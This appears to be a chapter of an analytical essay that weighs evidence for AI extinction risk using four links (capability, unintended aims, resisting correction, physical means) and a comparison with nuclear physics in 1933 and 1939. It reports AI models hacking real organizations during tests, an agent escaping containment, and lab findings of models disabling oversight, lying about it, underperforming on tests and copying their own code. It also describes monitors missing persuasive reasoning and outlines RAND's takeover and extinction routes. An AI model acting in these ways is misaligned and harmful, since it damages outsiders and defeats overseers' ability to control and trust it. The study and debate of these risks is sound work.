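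The surprises about AI still give superforecasters some reason to raise their estimates. In 2022 they put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1% if AI that matched or transformed human work arrived by 2070, more than four times their estimate without that condition in the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, superforecasters on a newer panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, with a median date of 2047 if it happened. The two panels had different members and used different definitions, but someone who held both opinions should now be closer to 1% than to 0.38%.

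In May and June 2026, the institute asked the newer panel about catastrophes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" meant that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant that it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The published results give no figure for extinction. If one in four such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians imply, the chance of extinction would be about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

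## What has been demonstrated about AI so far

Forecasts of extinction from AI are opinions, and a skeptic who applies the mechanism test wants to know what researchers have observed. While Coxon's resignation was in the news, the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that he had offered no "actual proof and receipts" (Fortune, 2026). She wanted evidence of negligence at Anthropic, while Marcus and Kaveh want similar evidence about extinction.

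How much evidence there is depends on which part of the AI extinction claim one asks about. The claim, at least in the version where AI does the killing, has four links:

1. AI outperforms people at consequential tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.
2. It pursues aims its makers did not intend.
3. People cannot correct it or switch it off.
4. It has a physical means of killing everyone.

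All four have to hold, but researchers have demonstrated some much more fully than others. The stages are the same as for the atomic bomb: a known source of power (1), a conceivable process (2), observed steps (3) and the whole process working (4).

### Outperforming people

Some of the clearest evidence about AI capability comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, AISI reported. The next best model averaged 16.

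AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20.

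The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, but switching off the safeguards makes sense for testing what AI can do. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a security team might notice and remove an intruder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the result important enough to tell organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

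Tests on real software and hardware also show large gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. However, neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

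Predictions that progress would stall have not held up well. An article published by Brookings, an American think tank, in July 2025 said there was no sign of rapid improvements like those of 2022 and 2023. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and could not yet plan and book a trip. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries.

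AI has therefore reached stage 4 for breaking into at least some computer networks. But to take control from people, a system would also have to do many other things well, such as running factories and winning over governments. Hacking is unusually easy to practice, because a program can try thousands of times and get immediate feedback on whether each attempt worked. The ability to outperform people at everything a takeover requires is still at stage 2, though researchers have observed several of the necessary skills.

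### Pursuing unintended aims

Researchers have known for years how an AI system can learn the wrong aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location because doing so had earned the same reward during training as collecting the coin.

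Anthropic disclosed much more serious cases on July 30, 2026, when it reported that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents affecting three organizations. It found a fourth in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

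The tests were standard exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of what the models did next:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
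- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts after concluding that it was working on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after finding no way to abort its task.

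In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that it had accepted those statements too quickly.

To find out whether Mythos 5's stated belief explained its actions, researchers restarted the model at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

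The assessment also contains findings that skeptics can cite. Each incident involved one copy of a model working alone on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond that exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

Several outsiders thought the incidents less alarming than they sounded. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted analysts who pointed out that none of it would have happened without prompting, and that it was unclear whether models were escaping on their own. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a test agent had escaped its enclosure and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argued that this was more a failure of containment than an attack, and that the same lessons applied to Anthropic's disclosure.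 Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be anytime soon.

They seem to be right about all of this, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been properly isolated. But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked real companies once there. The people running the tests wanted the exercise solved without harm to outsiders. The models tried to solve it and gave far too little weight to avoiding harm. This mismatch, which doesn't require a desire for power, is the sort Russell described in 2014.

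Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorized actions in a separate test, in which AISI had given it internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. AISI described the actions as sustained and directed at real people and organizations.

It is hard to say how common such behavior is. The four incidents involved seven runs, a tiny fraction of 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. In an Anthropic simulation that gave models a similar opportunity, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

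The incidents also partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that developers would notice a badly behaved robot and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. Anthropic responded with new tests, better monitoring and changes to training, and its newer models do better. But its checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe, and nobody noticed the January incident until August.

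Harmful behavior that the developers did not intend has thus reached stage 4. The usual argument for extinction also requires a system that keeps an unintended aim over a long period and acts on it when people object. Nobody has observed that outside a laboratory.

### Resisting correction

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. They think this could happen only if a system had the abilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them, and people deployed it with enough access to do damage. In February 2026, they concluded that current systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

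Most of the early signs come from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, researchers told a model that certain code was its own, and the model copied it to a new server when it had the chance. The models in such experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to keep running without permission, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

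Bengio and colleagues report that experts drew different conclusions from this evidence. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues say there is not enough evidence to tell how the behavior of today's systems would carry over to more capable ones.

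Some of its findings are already out of date. It said that systems could not yet work on their own for long periods, but each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, though those runs don't show that models can do this reliably. In September 2026, Axios listed five things AI would still have to get much better at before people could lose control of it: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The incidents and AISI's December results show real progress in gaining access, but they show much less about resisting shutdown.

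No model resisted being shut down in these incidents. The research model stopped of its own accord, and in some cases models tried to abandon the task. But Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts, so we can't learn from them what the models would have done if someone had tried to stop them partway through. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

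The finding that the models concealed nothing also needs qualifying. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure of its claims than it sounded. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive, but other monitors that Anthropic now uses would have caught it.

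The evidence so far is consistent with LeCun's view that someone could always switch the machine off. Current systems haven't tested that view much, since no one has seen one make a serious effort to stay on outside a laboratory. Models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. AI that people cannot correct is at stage 2. Researchers have observed some of the steps toward it in artificial settings, but never enough of them together to produce it.

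### Killing everyone

The most careful attempt to supply the explanation that Marcus wants, of how AI could kill everyone, comes from people who expected it to be impossible. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a team with an engineer and a mathematician that published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

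The researchers started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute it. They considered only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

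They looked at three routes to extinction. For nuclear war, they supposed that an AI system somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even this. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Like the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, they assumed something close to the worst case and found that even this would probably not cause extinction.

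Vermeer's team found pandemics more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To get the population below 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them in some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk, but concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

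Speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. Someone would have to make the gases on an enormous scale while hiding the purpose from everyone who might notice.

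On any of these routes, the team concluded, AI would fail unless it had four things:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running once there were no people left to maintain it.

AISI's results have some bearing on control of physical systems, since computers run most factories. But AISI used a simulated office network, which differs from the systems that run a chemical plant. The last requirement, that an AI system keep running without human workers, seems furthest from being met. If most people died, power stations and data centers would soon stop working, and the AI system would stop with them unless it had robots that could do nearly everything maintenance workers do.

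Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve but that "it is not absurd to say it could." He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits, and he recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

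Defenders of the AI extinction claim could object that the study examined the wrong danger. The study concludes that extinction is implausible on all three routes unless someone is trying to cause it. In the usual argument, AI isn't trying to cause extinction, and people die because it takes the land, energy and materials they need. The study doesn't examine that route, but Kaveh does and doubts that it could happen quickly.

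The argument that isolated communities would survive also assumes that people are still free to isolate themselves. An AI system that had already taken control of governments and industry could look for survivors over decades. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore depends partly on whether an AI system could take control.

The study still supports skeptics by showing that the obvious methods are much less deadly than most people would guess, and that intelligence alone isn't enough. But skeptics can no longer say that nobody has described a physical means of killing everyone. Two of the RAND routes are at stage 2, and nobody has shown that AI could carry out either.

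### The comparison with 1933 and 1939

People who argue about precedents usually ask whether AI today is more like nuclear physics in September 1933 or in March 1939. In September 1933, the mechanism test would have rejected a warning that proved right. In March 1939, physicists had just seen that fission releases secondary neutrons.

| | September 1933 | March 1939 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
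| Source of power | Energy of radium and split lithium, both measured | Energy of split uranium, also measured | Skill at hacking, programming and other tasks |
| Process | A chain reaction in some unknown element, at most | A chain reaction in uranium | An argument that highly capable systems would escape control |
| Observed steps | None | Fission and secondary neutrons | Harmful behavior nobody intended; resistance to oversight in laboratories |
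| What would settle it | Finding the right element | Counting the neutrons | No agreed measurement |

The argument for comparing AI now to nuclear weapons in 1933 is that the central idea is still conditional. Szilard could say what a suitable element would do, but not whether one existed. Defenders of the AI extinction claim can say what a system far more capable than people might do if it had the wrong aim, but nobody knows whether people will build one. Defenders may like this comparison because Szilard turned out to be right. Skeptics can reply that his first two candidate elements failed, and that many conditional ideas depend on conditions that are never met.

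AI today has far more money behind it than nuclear physics did in 1933. Szilard could not raise £2,000 to look for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, whereas several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build more capable AI. If a dangerous system is possible, someone is therefore much more likely to build it soon.

The case for comparing AI today to nuclear weapons in March 1939 rests on how much researchers have already observed and how fast that is changing, as AISI's results between April and December show. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into real systems during tests, so the problem isn't limited to one company's methods. To say today that no AI has ever acted harmfully against its makers' wishes is to ignore laboratory results, just as it would have been in 1939 to say that nuclear weapons had no demonstrated mechanism.

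But once physicists in 1939 knew roughly how many neutrons each split nucleus released, they could calculate whether a chain reaction was possible. Nobody can make a similar calculation from the AI incidents. We can't use how often Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a simulation to predict whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. Anthropic says that building tests to predict how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

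Experts also agree much less about AI than physicists did about fission. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an opinion essay from 2025, says physicists concluded within months of the discovery of fission that it could be used to build a bomb, whereas a decade of debate about AI has produced no such consensus. Within weeks, however, physicists had agreed only that uranium split, and Bohr and Tizard both still had doubts about a bomb in 1939.

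How much AI researchers appear to disagree can depend on the survey question. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with the 2023 survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can hold that estimate and still worry more about something that is already happening.

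The evidence about what AI can do and about unintended behavior looks more like the evidence for nuclear weapons in March 1939, while the evidence about losing control and killing everyone looks more like that of 1933. Extinction requires all four links, so the evidence for the AI extinction claim as a whole is closer to that of 1933. The claim that AI could cause serious harm without anyone intending it already has stronger evidence than nuclear weapons had in 1939.

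There is also a good case that neither 1933 nor 1939 fits, because the main doubt about a chain reaction in those years was about physics. A measurement of uranium stays true, but a result about one AI model may not hold for the next, so researchers have to keep repeating their measurements. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did, but AISI found in September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

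Much of the remaining doubt is about institutions. Bengio and colleagues say the danger depends on the importance of the systems an AI is connected to, the resources it can reach and what people allow it to do. Companies and governments decide all of these. A government could forbid companies to let AI run power grids, and a company under pressure from competitors could cut back on monitoring. The 2026 break-ins required both a model that would attack real systems and people who had left the test environment connected to the internet. Physicists working out in 1939 whether a chain reaction was possible did not have to account for such decisions, because no government could change the number of neutrons that uranium releases.
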